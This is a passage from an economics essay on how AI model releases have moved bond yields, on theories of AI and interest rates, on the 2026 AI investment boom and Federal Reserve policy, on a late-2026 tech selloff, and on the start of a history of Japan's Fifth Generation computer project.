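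The argument depends on growth raising interest rates, and the evidence for that is mixed. Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates, but several earlier studies, many of them using shorter-term rates, found a weak or negative relationship. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that growth "is not really one thing". If growth consists largely of new products, for example, a person who expects doctors in 2045 to sell treatments that do not exist today has a reason to save for them, even if she expects to be rich.

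### What happened to yields

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates changed around AI model releases, unlike Chow and colleagues, who studied the level of rates, which depends on many things besides AI. They used flagship models released in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. This period came after ChatGPT had made AI famous and before the American tariff announcements of 2025 disturbed the bond market. Fifteen release dates had a full window of 15 trading days on either side within those two years, from Google's chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 to OpenAI's o1 on 5 December 2024.

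For each date, the study measured the change in yields since 15 trading days earlier, then took the median of the fifteen changes. It covered ordinary Treasury bonds, Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and company bonds. By the end of the window, the median yield had fallen by more than 0.1 percentage points in most series. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years by about 3 percent.

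Most of the fall in yields came in the five trading days before a release, and yields were still lower three weeks after it. The results were clearest for longer bonds. If release dates had no connection with yields, a median change as extreme as the one observed would arise by chance 3.8 percent of the time for 30-year Treasury bonds, 15 percent for ten-year bonds and 23 percent for one-year bonds. Company bond yields fell about as much as Treasury yields, so the gap between them hardly changed.

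Yields typically moved by about the usual amount around the releases, but more of the movements than expected were falls. Andrews and Farboodi had expected larger movements, up after some releases and down after others, if investors learned a lot from them.

### What the fall would mean for investors' beliefs

To infer how beliefs had changed from the fall in yields, Andrews and Farboodi fitted the equation to interest rates for lending five to ten years ahead. Rates for all those years had fallen by about the same amount. Uncertainty has a larger effect on rates further ahead, so it was probably not the cause. The remaining possible causes were changed beliefs about growth and changed beliefs about doom or bliss.

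The common fall was 0.208 percentage points per release, compared with an average day in the sample. If it all came from doom and bliss, investors cut their yearly probability of either by 0.208 points at the average release. If it all came from growth, they cut expected yearly growth by 0.208/γ points, because each point of growth moves the interest rate by γ points. Economists disagree about the value of γ, and it matters a great deal:

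| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Fall in expected growth per release | Sum over fifteen releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half | 0.208 points | 3.12 points |
| 2 | One quarter | 0.104 points | 1.56 points |
| 4 | One sixteenth | 0.052 points | 0.78 points |

The totals across the releases are hard to believe. With γ at 1, investors would have cut their growth forecasts by more than the American economy usually grows in a year. On the other reading, they would have cut the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 3.12 points, so it must have been at least 3.12 percent to begin with. That amounts to about 60 percent over thirty years, and few bond traders can have believed that at the start of 2023. Adding up the changes is not strictly valid, since some of the release windows overlap and investors may have revised their beliefs upwards on other days. Even so, the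 totals suggest that something else explains at least part of the fall.

It is also unclear why a better AI model should lower anybody's growth forecast. The models might have disappointed investors, or impressed them but left them pessimistic about the effect on consumption. Andrews and Farboodi checked forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. Around the releases, the predicted date for a "weakly general" AI moved earlier, but the date for a more demanding kind of general AI did not clearly move. If bond investors think like Metaculus forecasters, this is some evidence that the releases did not disappoint them.

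### How far the tests settle it

Yields began to fall before the models were released. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this to leaks, which is plausible because laboratories often gave outside experts early access. But the early fall could also mean that something else pushed yields down and the releases happened to follow.

The windows are also long enough to include much other news. Each covers 31 trading days, and together the fifteen cover about two thirds of the trading days in 2023 and 2024.

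Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test. They drew fifteen trading days at random from the same two years, treated them as release dates, and calculated the median change in yields around them. They repeated this 5,000 times to see how often chance alone produces a fall as large as the real one. The windows around random dates are also long and overlapping, and they include central bank decisions and inflation reports, so the test accounts for much of the ordinary noise. It also works with small samples, for which standard formulas are unreliable.

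The test assumes that the laboratories' release dates are as good as random, but they may not be. Releases came more often in 2024 than in 2023, and one laboratory may hurry out a model because a rival has just released one. Four of the six release dates in 2023 also coincided with large movements in yields that had other causes. One was 14 March, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank sent investors into safe government bonds. The other three fell between 3 November and 6 December, during a steep fall in yields as investors came to expect the Federal Reserve to stop raising rates.

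Andrews and Farboodi checked for this by leaving out every possible set of one, two or three dates. Yields still fell, but with two or three dates left out, the result was statistically significant only for some maturities and at some points in the window. They did not try leaving out sets of four. The nine dates in 2024 come closest to a test without the troubled dates. Yields fell by a similar amount around them at many points in the window, but the fall was no longer statistically significant by the end.

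Other checks gave the result more support. Yields did not fall in the same way around Federal Reserve meetings or large technology conferences. The result also held when the random dates came only from days with inflation reports, jobs reports or Treasury auctions. A shorter window would strengthen the evidence. According to Blockworks' *The AI bull case for bonds*, a paper cited by the economist Hanno Lustig found that yields fell by an average of 0.066 percentage points in the three days around a release and 0.09 over 15 days, so most of the fall came close to the release.

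A permutation test can show that a pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but not what investors had learned or whether the timing of the releases depended on some other event that also moved the bond market.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in that sample were closed, meaning customers could use them only through the developer's service. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone can download, modify and run it on their own computers. The economist Daniel Björkegren repeated the analysis in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), using 24 closed and 23 open releases between November 2022 and August 2025. The open models came from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

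With so many releases, the average trading day fell inside about two windows. Björkegren therefore used a regression that assumes each day's change in yields is the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day. If a day comes two days after one release and ten days before another, the regression splits the change between them.

The earlier result held for closed releases. Thirty-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below their trend in the third week after the release. Around open releases they were 0.11 to 0.15 points above it. The pooled effect across all 47 releases was close to zero. The total change in investors' beliefs over the period may therefore have been much smaller than the earlier sums suggest.

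Open models are also usually somewhat less capable than closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren split the releases by the model's quality, by its distance from the best model of the day, and by whether forecasters then expected general AI sooner, and split the open ones by country. None of these explained the pattern as well as openness did.

Björkegren's evidence that yields rise around open releases is weaker than his evidence that open and closed releases differ. The rise is within the range of chance in several versions of the analysis, including the one that uses medians instead of the regression. The difference is hard to explain by expected growth alone, because both kinds of release bring news of similar technology. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more firms to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would raise rates. Investors may also expect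 open and closed AI to benefit different people. Or the two kinds of release may have coincided by chance with different conditions in the bond market.

### Thirty releases through December 2025

In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi published a much revised version of their paper. It covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and adopts Björkegren's regression. The main sample no longer includes DeepSeek, so all the flagship models in the sample are closed.

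Yields fell again in a test whose random dates matched the number of real releases in each calendar year, which removes the objection about 2024 having more releases than 2023. Andrews and Farboodi also corrected for testing many bonds at once, since some would look significant by luck. After this correction, a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time with windows of 15 days on either side, and 13 percent of the time with windows of 30 days. Most economists would not count the 30-day result as evidence.

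A second test does not assume random release dates. It keeps the real dates, with their clustering, and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases affect yields, the fall should be largest when the yields are correctly aligned with the release dates. The corrected probability was 8 percent for the shorter windows and 15 percent for the longer ones, so this test supports the result only weakly. The test also used fewer releases, because shifting the yields requires many months of data after the last release.

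The most informative additional test split the releases by how forecasts of general AI changed. The date forecast on Metaculus moved earlier for 17 of the releases and later for 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group and changed little around the second. The falls also tended to be larger where forecasts had moved further, but only within the shorter windows. Random timing would not produce a difference that matched the forecasters' reactions, so the split makes it more likely that bond investors were responding to AI. It also makes disappointment with the models an unlikely explanation for the falls.

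Yields did not rise around the second group, which is odd if those releases brought bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect the releases were still mildly good news. Metaculus forecasters also estimated the chance of human-level AI before 2040, and on average that estimate rose slightly even around the releases after which they pushed back their date for general AI.

The revised estimates are about half the size of the earlier ones. The average release now corresponds to a fall of 0.098 points in the yearly probability of doom or bliss or, with γ at 2, a fall of 0.049 points in expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi also found evidence that doom and bliss are not the whole explanation. Either event would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally useless, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. Instead, ordinary long-term bonds gained more, which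 suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

The revised paper does not fully settle the disagreement with Björkegren. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open, but Björkegren's sample included many more open releases. Both samples end before 2026, so they don't cover Anthropic's work agents or the models that followed them.

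### A model in which people save more and rates still rise

If investors are learning that AI will arrive sooner, some theories predict a much larger rise in rates than the simple growth argument does. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Caleb Maresca, 2025) presents one such theory, in which AI one day replaces all human workers at once. The wages they used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it, so everyone has a reason to get richer before that day and saves far more.

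Normally more saving pushes interest rates down. In Maresca's model it does lower the return on machines and buildings, because there are more of them. But owning machines and buildings, which he calls capital, also gives a household a larger share of the future AI wages, and lending money through a bond does not. Leaving aside differences in how much people value money before and after AI arrives, the relation is

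interest rate on bonds ≈ return on capital + p × λ × (value of future AI wages ÷ total capital)

where p is the chance that AI arrives in the coming year and λ measures how strongly wealth determines a household's share. At λ = 0 everyone gets the same share, and at λ = 1 a household with 10 percent more wealth gets 10 percent more AI labour.

Suppose that capital returns 3 percent, p is 5 percent, λ is 1, and future AI wages are worth 1.4 times all the capital in the economy. Someone who invests $100 in capital earns $3 and has a 5 percent chance of receiving a claim worth $140. That chance is worth $7 on average, so they would want at least about 10 percent interest to lend the money instead.

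Maresca calculated rates with two sets of forecasts, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus:

| Forecast | Length of loan | Rate if λ = 0 | Rate if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | One year | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| Cotra | Thirty years | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | One year | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Metaculus | Thirty years | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Most of the effect comes from having any competition at all. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only about two more points to the one-year rate under the Metaculus forecast. All households in the model are alike and save equally, so each consumes less for years and ends up with the same share it would have had without competing.

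The evidence from bonds goes against this mechanism. Maresca's model predicts a rise in yields, but they fell around the releases after which forecasters expected AI sooner. Open models put AI within reach of more people, which should weaken the race for wealth and so hold rates down compared with closed models, but Björkegren found the reverse. Such a race could still begin, since most households may not have thought about it yet. The model's predictions are also extreme. Households save about 80 percent of output at first, which Maresca concedes is unrealistic, and productivity grows 30 percent a year once AI arrives.

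### How yields could fall while growth rises

Maresca has since shown that AI could lower rates. The abstract of his later paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the interest rate on safe loans still falls to almost zero. In this model, AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, while other people may lose wages, and those who expect to be poorer accept very low rates in exchange for safety. Average growth is then a poor guide to the prospects of the people who set bond prices. The economist Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result, but in his account rates fall because AI makes rich households richer and they save much of what they gain.

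In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post in the newsletter The Two Cents, Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron question the usual explanation for the fall in yields, that investors had cut their growth forecasts. They argue that faster growth would bring in more tax and make the government's debt safer, so investors would accept lower yields on it. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this. The price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around most of the releases, and yields on company bonds fell along with those on government bonds. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between the two yields should have widened.

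The bond manager PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for the risk of holding long bonds. If so, part of the fall reflects investors' greater willingness to hold long bonds as a safe asset, and could have happened without any change in their forecasts of growth or short-term interest rates.

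These theories all concern investors' expectations about the distant future, but AI companies also affect interest rates by borrowing now. Treasury yields were rising by August 2026, and *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (Axios, 2026) listed that borrowing among the causes, along with fears about inflation and the government's growing debt. A new model can therefore lower yields in the weeks around its release, while the spending needed to build the next one raises them over the rest of the year.

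## The AI investment boom as a bet on later productivity

A company that builds an AI data centre pays for it before it knows how many customers will want to use it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest builders, spent about $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, and forecasts for 2027 approach $1 trillion, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Their spending would have to grow about 70 percent a year to get there. All private investment in the United States, including houses and factories, comes to about $5.5 trillion a year, so five companies could soon account for almost a fifth of it. (The comparison is rough, since they also build abroad.)

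### Spending, borrowing and productivity so far

The big cloud companies (hyperscalers) used to pay for their data centres out of profits. In 2026, most of the American ones spent more on AI than they earned in cash from their business, so their free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) turned negative. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, cites the European Central Bank for this finding and for forecasts that America's biggest technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

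Companies increasingly fill the gap with debt, some of which does not appear on their balance sheets. For example, a separate company may borrow to build a data centre and then rent it to the cloud company. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026), the extra interest on hyperscalers' debt remained high because the companies were issuing so many bonds with such long maturities.

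Productivity has not yet risen to match. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.11 percent a year between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025, below its historical average of 1.23 percent. Over the four quarters of 2025 it grew by only 0.32 percent. These figures adjust for how intensively firms use workers and equipment, which otherwise makes productivity look better in a boom. Through early 2026, the same measure was still on a downward trend that began in 2024.

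Output per hour of work looks better than total factor productivity. It grew about 2.4 percent a year over the three years to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*. The two measures differ partly because giving each worker more equipment raises output per hour without raising total factor productivity. The improvement also began before most companies used AI. Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, noted in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026) that growth in output per hour then slowed to 1.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. His staff put the chance that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth at 25 percent.

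Firms that adopt a new technology first spend money on training, software and reorganisation, and the benefits come later, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. Economists call this pattern the J-curve. Weak figures at this stage are therefore not evidence that the bet is failing.

### How good news raises demand before supply

Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier developed the theory of news shocks in a series of papers in the 2000s. In an earlier theory, recessions happened because technology got worse, which many economists found implausible. In Beaudry and Portier's account, a boom can start when people learn that productivity will rise and end when they realise they expected too much, even if productivity keeps growing throughout.

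Suppose an economy can produce 100 units a year, and people learn that in three years it will be able to produce 104. Households expect higher incomes and spend some of that money early, so consumption rises from 80 units to 81. Firms want new machines ready in time, so investment rises from 20 units to 22. Demand is now 103, but the economy can still normally produce only 100. Employers can raise output a little with overtime and longer running hours, and the rest of the extra demand raises prices or draws in imports. If capacity reaches 104 on time, supply catches up. If it never does, households have spent income they will not receive, and firms own machines they do not need.

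People usually want to work less when they become richer, so the theory has to explain why they work more after such news. One explanation is that the new equipment makes each hour of work more valuable, which raises wages and encourages people to work longer.

In the AI boom, firms have behaved much as the theory predicts, but households may not have. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, doubts that many people connect a richer future economy with being richer themselves. He thinks AI has raised their spending through the stock market instead. Between ChatGPT's release and late July 2026, the S&P 500 rose 80 percent, led by technology companies. People spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth, so McKay estimates that the extra wealth added 0.5 to 1 percent of national output to consumption each year. Most of that spending comes from rich households,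 since the wealthiest tenth own almost 90 percent of American shares and share funds.

As the theory predicts, prices have also risen for memory, steel and electricity, which data centres use. In June 2026, Apple raised the price of its iPad Air by 25 percent. Software prices used to fall but have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared, even though firms use AI most for programming. These price indexes are imperfect, because they count items such as flash drives as software.

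The theory fits total investment less well. Private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of American output since 2018, because housing investment fell while spending on data centres rose. The Federal Reserve kept interest rates high to fight inflation, which discouraged home building. Data centres also compete with houses for builders, materials and loans, so some AI investment has displaced other investment.

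### What followed earlier news, 1984 to 2019

Economists have tried to measure these effects with data from before the current boom. In *What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?*, a Richmond Fed brief, Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2025) used quarterly US data from 1984 to 2019 on ten variables, including productivity, output, investment, wages, share prices and inflation.

Nobody recorded when people learned about future productivity, so the economists had to infer it. They used a statistical model of ten variables, each of which depends on past values of all ten. They then combined the movements the model left unexplained into a single shock, chosen to best account for changes in productivity over the following ten years while having no effect on productivity at first. They treat that shock as news about future productivity.

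Share prices rose immediately after the news, and output, consumption, investment, employment and stocks of unsold goods rose soon after. Productivity barely moved for several quarters, started to climb after two to three years and peaked after about ten. If AI follows the same course, low productivity growth in 2025 is to be expected even if investors are right about AI.

Görtz and colleagues call the application to AI a thought experiment. Their method can identify news about future productivity only after productivity has risen, and too little time has passed to do this for AI. Any gains in recent years may also come from older technologies. The estimates therefore show the typical order of events, but not how large AI's effect will be.

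The method is also limited as a guide to a bet, because it picks out shocks that productivity later confirmed and so mostly describes what happens after news that was true. A wave of optimism that came to nothing would look like an ordinary rise in demand, and the method would mostly leave it out.

### Three paths in the St. Louis Fed's model

To study false news, economists need a model in which they can choose whether the promised productivity gain happens. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan used the St. Louis Fed's model of the American economy, in which households, firms and the central bank all respond to what they expect. In every version, people receive news that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters. Households then spend more, firms invest a little more, and output and inflation rise above normal.

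**The gains arrive on time.** The central bank raises interest rates during the year of waiting, which holds back some of the extra demand. Higher productivity then lets the economy produce more, and inflation falls back towards 2 percent. The central bank cuts rates, and investment keeps growing strongly because the new technology has made equipment more profitable.

If the productivity gains arrive but the central bank never raises rates, output and inflation jump much more at the start, and inflation stays high even after productivity rises. Higher productivity also raises the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. If the central bank holds its rate at 3.5 percent while the neutral rate rises from 3 to 4 percent, its policy goes from mildly restraining demand to stimulating it.

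**The gains never come.** The first three quarters are the same as on the first path, because nobody knows that the news is false. In the fourth quarter people find out, and output and investment growth drop sharply. Inflation stays high because the boom raised demand and the economy's capacity never caught up. The central bank keeps interest rates above normal despite the slowdown, so the economy has a long period of weak growth and high inflation.

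The second path is a reason not to cut interest rates in response to expected productivity gains, even if those gains do arrive. How far this applies to AI depends on some strong simplifying assumptions. The example assumes a wait of one year, but Görtz and colleagues found that productivity took two to three years to begin rising. A longer wait gives demand more time to get ahead of supply. The third path also assumes that everyone discovers the mistake in the same quarter. Real investors would argue for years about whether AI had failed or was late, and spending would probably fall more gradually.

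Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan point to another simplification in their model: the central bank's actions don't affect whether productivity rises. If the technology already exists but firms still have to buy equipment and learn to use it, high interest rates could slow its adoption and delay the gains the central bank is waiting for.

### Evidence from patents, company calls and newspapers

Three studies look directly for the effects of AI news. Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025), in *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, used patents as a record of new inventions. They collected about 550,000 British patent documents filed between 1982 and 2022, labelled a sample by hand, and trained a program to identify those about AI. Firms may file more patents when they expect good times, so the economists kept only the variation in AI patents that Bank of England forecasts and similar influences could not predict.

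After an unexpected rise in AI patents, output, investment, wages and hours worked increased, and unemployment fell. Unlike in the American estimates, productivity rose within the first three months, and the increase peaked at about 0.15 percent. When the economists repeated the analysis with other patents, productivity was flat at first and then rose slowly, as in most earlier research. They conclude that AI spreads faster than other technologies because most AI patents concern software and data processing, which firms can start using quickly.

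The quick response makes the study less useful as evidence of anticipation. If productivity rises in the same quarter as the patents, firms may already be using the inventions, and that use would explain the growth in output. The data also end in 2022, before the spending boom and before most people had tried a chatbot. American productivity has not jumped similarly since then, although an effect of 0.15 percent would be easy to miss among the other changes in the figures.

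Company data fit the slower pattern. In *Research in Commotion*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Soto (2025) measured how closely managers' answers on investor calls at 4,589 companies resembled leading computer science papers. Companies with more research-like answers had higher share valuations, and a sharp rise in the resemblance went with about a year of faster growth in capital spending. Soto found no significant effect on sales per employee or staff numbers. Simply using the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" made no significant difference to valuations, so investors seemed to distinguish technical discussion from fashionable terms. The links with valuation and investment also appear in data that end in 2015, so generative AI did not create them.

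News about AI can also make people less certain, which discourages spending. Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, built a monthly index from articles in American and European newspapers and news agencies that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty or risk. The index jumped when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when the American government issued an order on AI safety that October, and when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Reyes then separated this uncertainty from the good news about productivity in the same articles.

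A rise in AI uncertainty lowered share prices sharply and for a long time. Hours worked fell temporarily, and wages fell for longer. Employment and industrial output fell only slightly. Employers seem to have kept their trained staff but cut their hours while they waited to see what the technology would do. Reyes suggests that workers also bargained less firmly because they could not tell what other jobs would be open to them. His data end in April 2025. The search terms include the names of companies such as Apple and Amazon, so some of the articles found may concern those companies' ordinary business risks.

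The British and newspaper studies reach opposite results but are compatible, because the British study measures the effect of more AI inventions and the newspaper study measures the effect of more doubt about AI. A single model release can bring both. The simple theory assumes that everyone believes the promise in a news shock, so actual AI announcements probably raise demand by less than it predicts.

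### Present customers and expected ones

Some AI investment meets existing demand and is not a bet on distant productivity. An example is a cloud company that buys chips because customers are already waiting for computing capacity.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and lasts five years. It has to bring in $2 billion a year after running costs to recover the money, without interest. If present customers provide $1.2 billion of that each year and are likely to stay, their payments can be expected to cover $6 billion of the cost. The other $4 billion is a bet on future customers.

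Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the whole industry because they would need to know how full the data centres are, how long customers have committed to pay and whether those customers can afford it. Companies publish their total capital spending but rarely disclose these details. Free cash flow is a poor substitute because a company can have negative cash flow in the year it builds a data centre that customers have already fully booked, and profits from advertising or online shopping can hide a data centre's losses.

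The available figures do show strong demand today. In November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The European Central Bank found that hyperscalers' profits had so far broadly kept pace with expectations. At the Federal Reserve's September meeting, the official who runs its market operations attributed the year's rise in share prices entirely to strong actual and expected profits, because the price investors paid per dollar of profit had fallen.

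Nvidia's revenue comes largely from other companies' investment, so it earns income now from purchases that are part of the buyers' bet on AI. Nvidia has also invested in some of its customers and backed loans for their data centres, so some of the demand for its chips depends on its own money. Analysts' profit forecasts may also assume that the boom continues.

Spending that companies have announced but not yet made is easier to classify as a bet than current spending, because it can only serve future customers. In May 2026, Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, put announced data-centre plans at roughly $1.5 trillion. Some of the chips that companies are buying now serve existing customers, but much of the planned expansion depends on growth that has not happened yet.

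### Whether to cut interest rates on promised gains

Before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh argued that AI justified lower interest rates. In a newspaper article in late 2025, he called AI a "significant disinflationary force". If AI lets firms produce more with the same staff and equipment, the economy can grow faster without pushing up prices, and the central bank has less reason to restrain it. President Donald Trump, who chose Warsh, also wanted lower rates.

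Other officials disagreed, mainly about timing. At the January 2026 meeting, some expected a productivity boom to bring inflation down, while others worried about high share prices and opaque private lending for AI, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in the spring that she was optimistic, but companies had told her they had not yet seen the productivity gains. Cook warned that demand for chips, construction workers, electricity and water was already raising prices.

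Musalem, who describes himself as an optimist about AI, makes the most complete argument against early interest rate cuts in a May 2026 speech. His first point is that higher productivity does not always call for lower rates. A one-time gain lowers inflation by making goods cheaper to produce. But if productivity keeps growing faster for many years, people expect to be much richer, so they borrow and invest more. Demand can then grow by more than costs fall, and the central bank has to set higher rates. For the same reason, bond yields should rise when investors expect AI to speed up growth, although yields mostly fell around model releases.

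The case for cutting rates therefore depends on the gains from AI coming soon and lowering costs by more than they raise spending. On this theory, someone who expects AI to transform the economy for decades has a reason to favour higher rates.

Supporters of lower rates often cite the 1990s, when the Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan recognised that computers were raising productivity and did not raise rates, although the economy seemed to be growing too fast. Musalem answers that higher productivity did not lead the Fed to cut rates either. Its main rate stayed above 5 percent, more than 3 points above inflation, and it cut rates in 1998 because of a financial crisis abroad. Cheap imports and a recession in Asia were also lowering prices at the time. In the 1970s, by contrast, officials overestimated productivity growth and let inflation take hold, and it took a severe recession to end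 it.

Another argument for cutting interest rates is that cheaper borrowing would speed up investment in AI and bring the productivity gains sooner. Musalem replies that this requires faith in both the technology and the central bank's ability to influence it. If the public came to doubt that inflation would ever return to 2 percent, lenders would demand higher long-term rates, and AI investment would become more expensive.

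By the summer the debate had moved towards raising interest rates. Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) reported that at the June meeting almost all officials thought rates would probably have to rise if AI demand, war in the Middle East or tariffs kept inflation high. At the July meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026), several officials thought AI investment had raised only certain prices, such as computer equipment prices, while several others thought it was already raising prices in general or soon would.

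On 16 September the Federal Reserve raised its rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. It was the first change under Warsh (Irwin 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*), and the vote was unanimous. In October officials voted ten to two to hold the rate, and Cook was one of the two who wanted another rise (Gioino 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). A few of those who voted to hold called it "a close call". By mid-November traders saw a rise in December as almost certain (Rogers 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*).

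The Federal Reserve thus raised rates under a chairman who had argued that AI would allow it to cut them. Inflation excluding food and energy was 3.4 percent in August, which the bank's staff attributed to tariffs, energy prices and demand for AI equipment. The vote does not prove the chairman's view of AI wrong, because officials were responding to current inflation and did not need to agree about productivity in the 2030s.

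### The fall in AI shares, October to November 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October. On 5 November it fell 5.5 percent, which left it nearly 12 percent below that record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 9 percent that day, and those of its rival AMD fell 17 percent.

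Most reports blamed the selloff on the American midterm elections two days earlier. The Democrats won, and voters in several places backed limits on data centres. According to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026), investors foresaw an early end to the building boom. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could endanger about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity they expected American builders to add in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. The price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, rose to a record. The elections cannot easily explain all of the timing, because investors could already trade on the results on 4 November.

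A second, steeper fall followed. On 20 November the Nasdaq lost 5.3 percent and closed at 22,618, below where it had started the year, and the S&P 500 fell for the seventh day in a row, according to CBS News' *6 reasons stocks are falling, and what you should do about it* (2026). That week the Nasdaq fell 10 percent in its worst week since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value.

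Croucher gives several reasons. Yields on ten-year government bonds were near 5 percent and the Federal Reserve was expected to raise rates again, which lowers the present value of profits that are years away. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in the largest such sale ever, which tested how much investors would pay for an AI company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier that month over a personal scandal, and the company's shares fell 23 percent in the week despite record revenue. The board reinstated him on Monday 23 November, and the shares rose sharply.

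An event study gives a rough estimate of how much the scandal lowered Nvidia's share price. If the shares usually move 1.7 times as much as the Nasdaq, a 10 percent fall in the index predicts a 17 percent fall in Nvidia, which leaves about 6 points of its actual fall to attribute to news about the company. The true figure is probably larger, because Nvidia makes up a good part of the index and pulled it down. The market as a whole has no similar benchmark. The elections, the moves in interest rates, the scandal and the share sale all came within three weeks of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

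Hardly any of these explanations involve disappointment with what AI can do. Investors seem to have reconsidered mainly the cost of capital, the freedom to build and the chance of earning a return. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, described the selling as panic and advised against joining it. US share futures rose sharply on 23 November. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager, thought that slower spending would leave the hyperscalers with more cash and make the boom last longer.

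A lasting fall in share prices would weaken the boom through the same wealth effect that supported it. At McKay's 3 cents on the dollar, a permanent loss of $4 trillion would reduce household spending by about $120 billion a year. Builders that depend on loans would suffer sooner, because lenders who doubt their prospects would charge them more, and some projects would no longer be worth finishing.

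The European Central Bank warned in November that a boom financed by debt could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. That happened to the American telephone and internet companies of the late 1990s. They borrowed heavily to lay cables for future traffic. Demand eventually filled the networks, but it grew too slowly to save many of the companies from bankruptcy.

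## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the state programmes they provoked, 1981 to 1992

Governments also act on announcements. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a plan for computers that would reason, translate and hold conversations within about ten years. Within three years Britain, the European Community and the United States had started research programmes worth more than $2 billion in total, and officials often cited Japan as the reason. The Japanese project ended without the machines that MITI had promised.

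### The plan and its audience

Engineers sorted computers into generations by their parts: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips holding many thousands of transistors. MITI's fifth generation would instead be defined by how it worked. Ordinary computers carried out one instruction at a time, while the new ones would use many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored knowledge.

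The planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer enters facts and rules and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. Given the facts that Kyoto is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, and a rule that "in" carries over from one place to the next, it can work out that Kyoto is in Asia. Each such step is a logical inference. Workstations of the time performed about 100,000 inferences a second, and MITI wanted between 100 million and 1 billion.

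In 1979 MITI commissioned a three-year study from the Japan Information Processing Development Centre. The centre's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) came out in English a month before the Tokyo conference. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a thesis on the British response, reports that observers from fifteen countries attended. In 1982 MITI and the Japanese computer makers set up a research institute, ICOT, to carry out the plan.

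Publicity was part of the project's purpose. Other countries accused Japan of copying their technology, and the planners wanted to counter this with a pioneering project whose results were open. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, quoted another of their reasons, that the work would "provide our country with bargaining power". Foreign companies mostly saw the project as a bid to lead the world computer market. Some people also suspected that MITI was inviting foreign academics in order to take their ideas.

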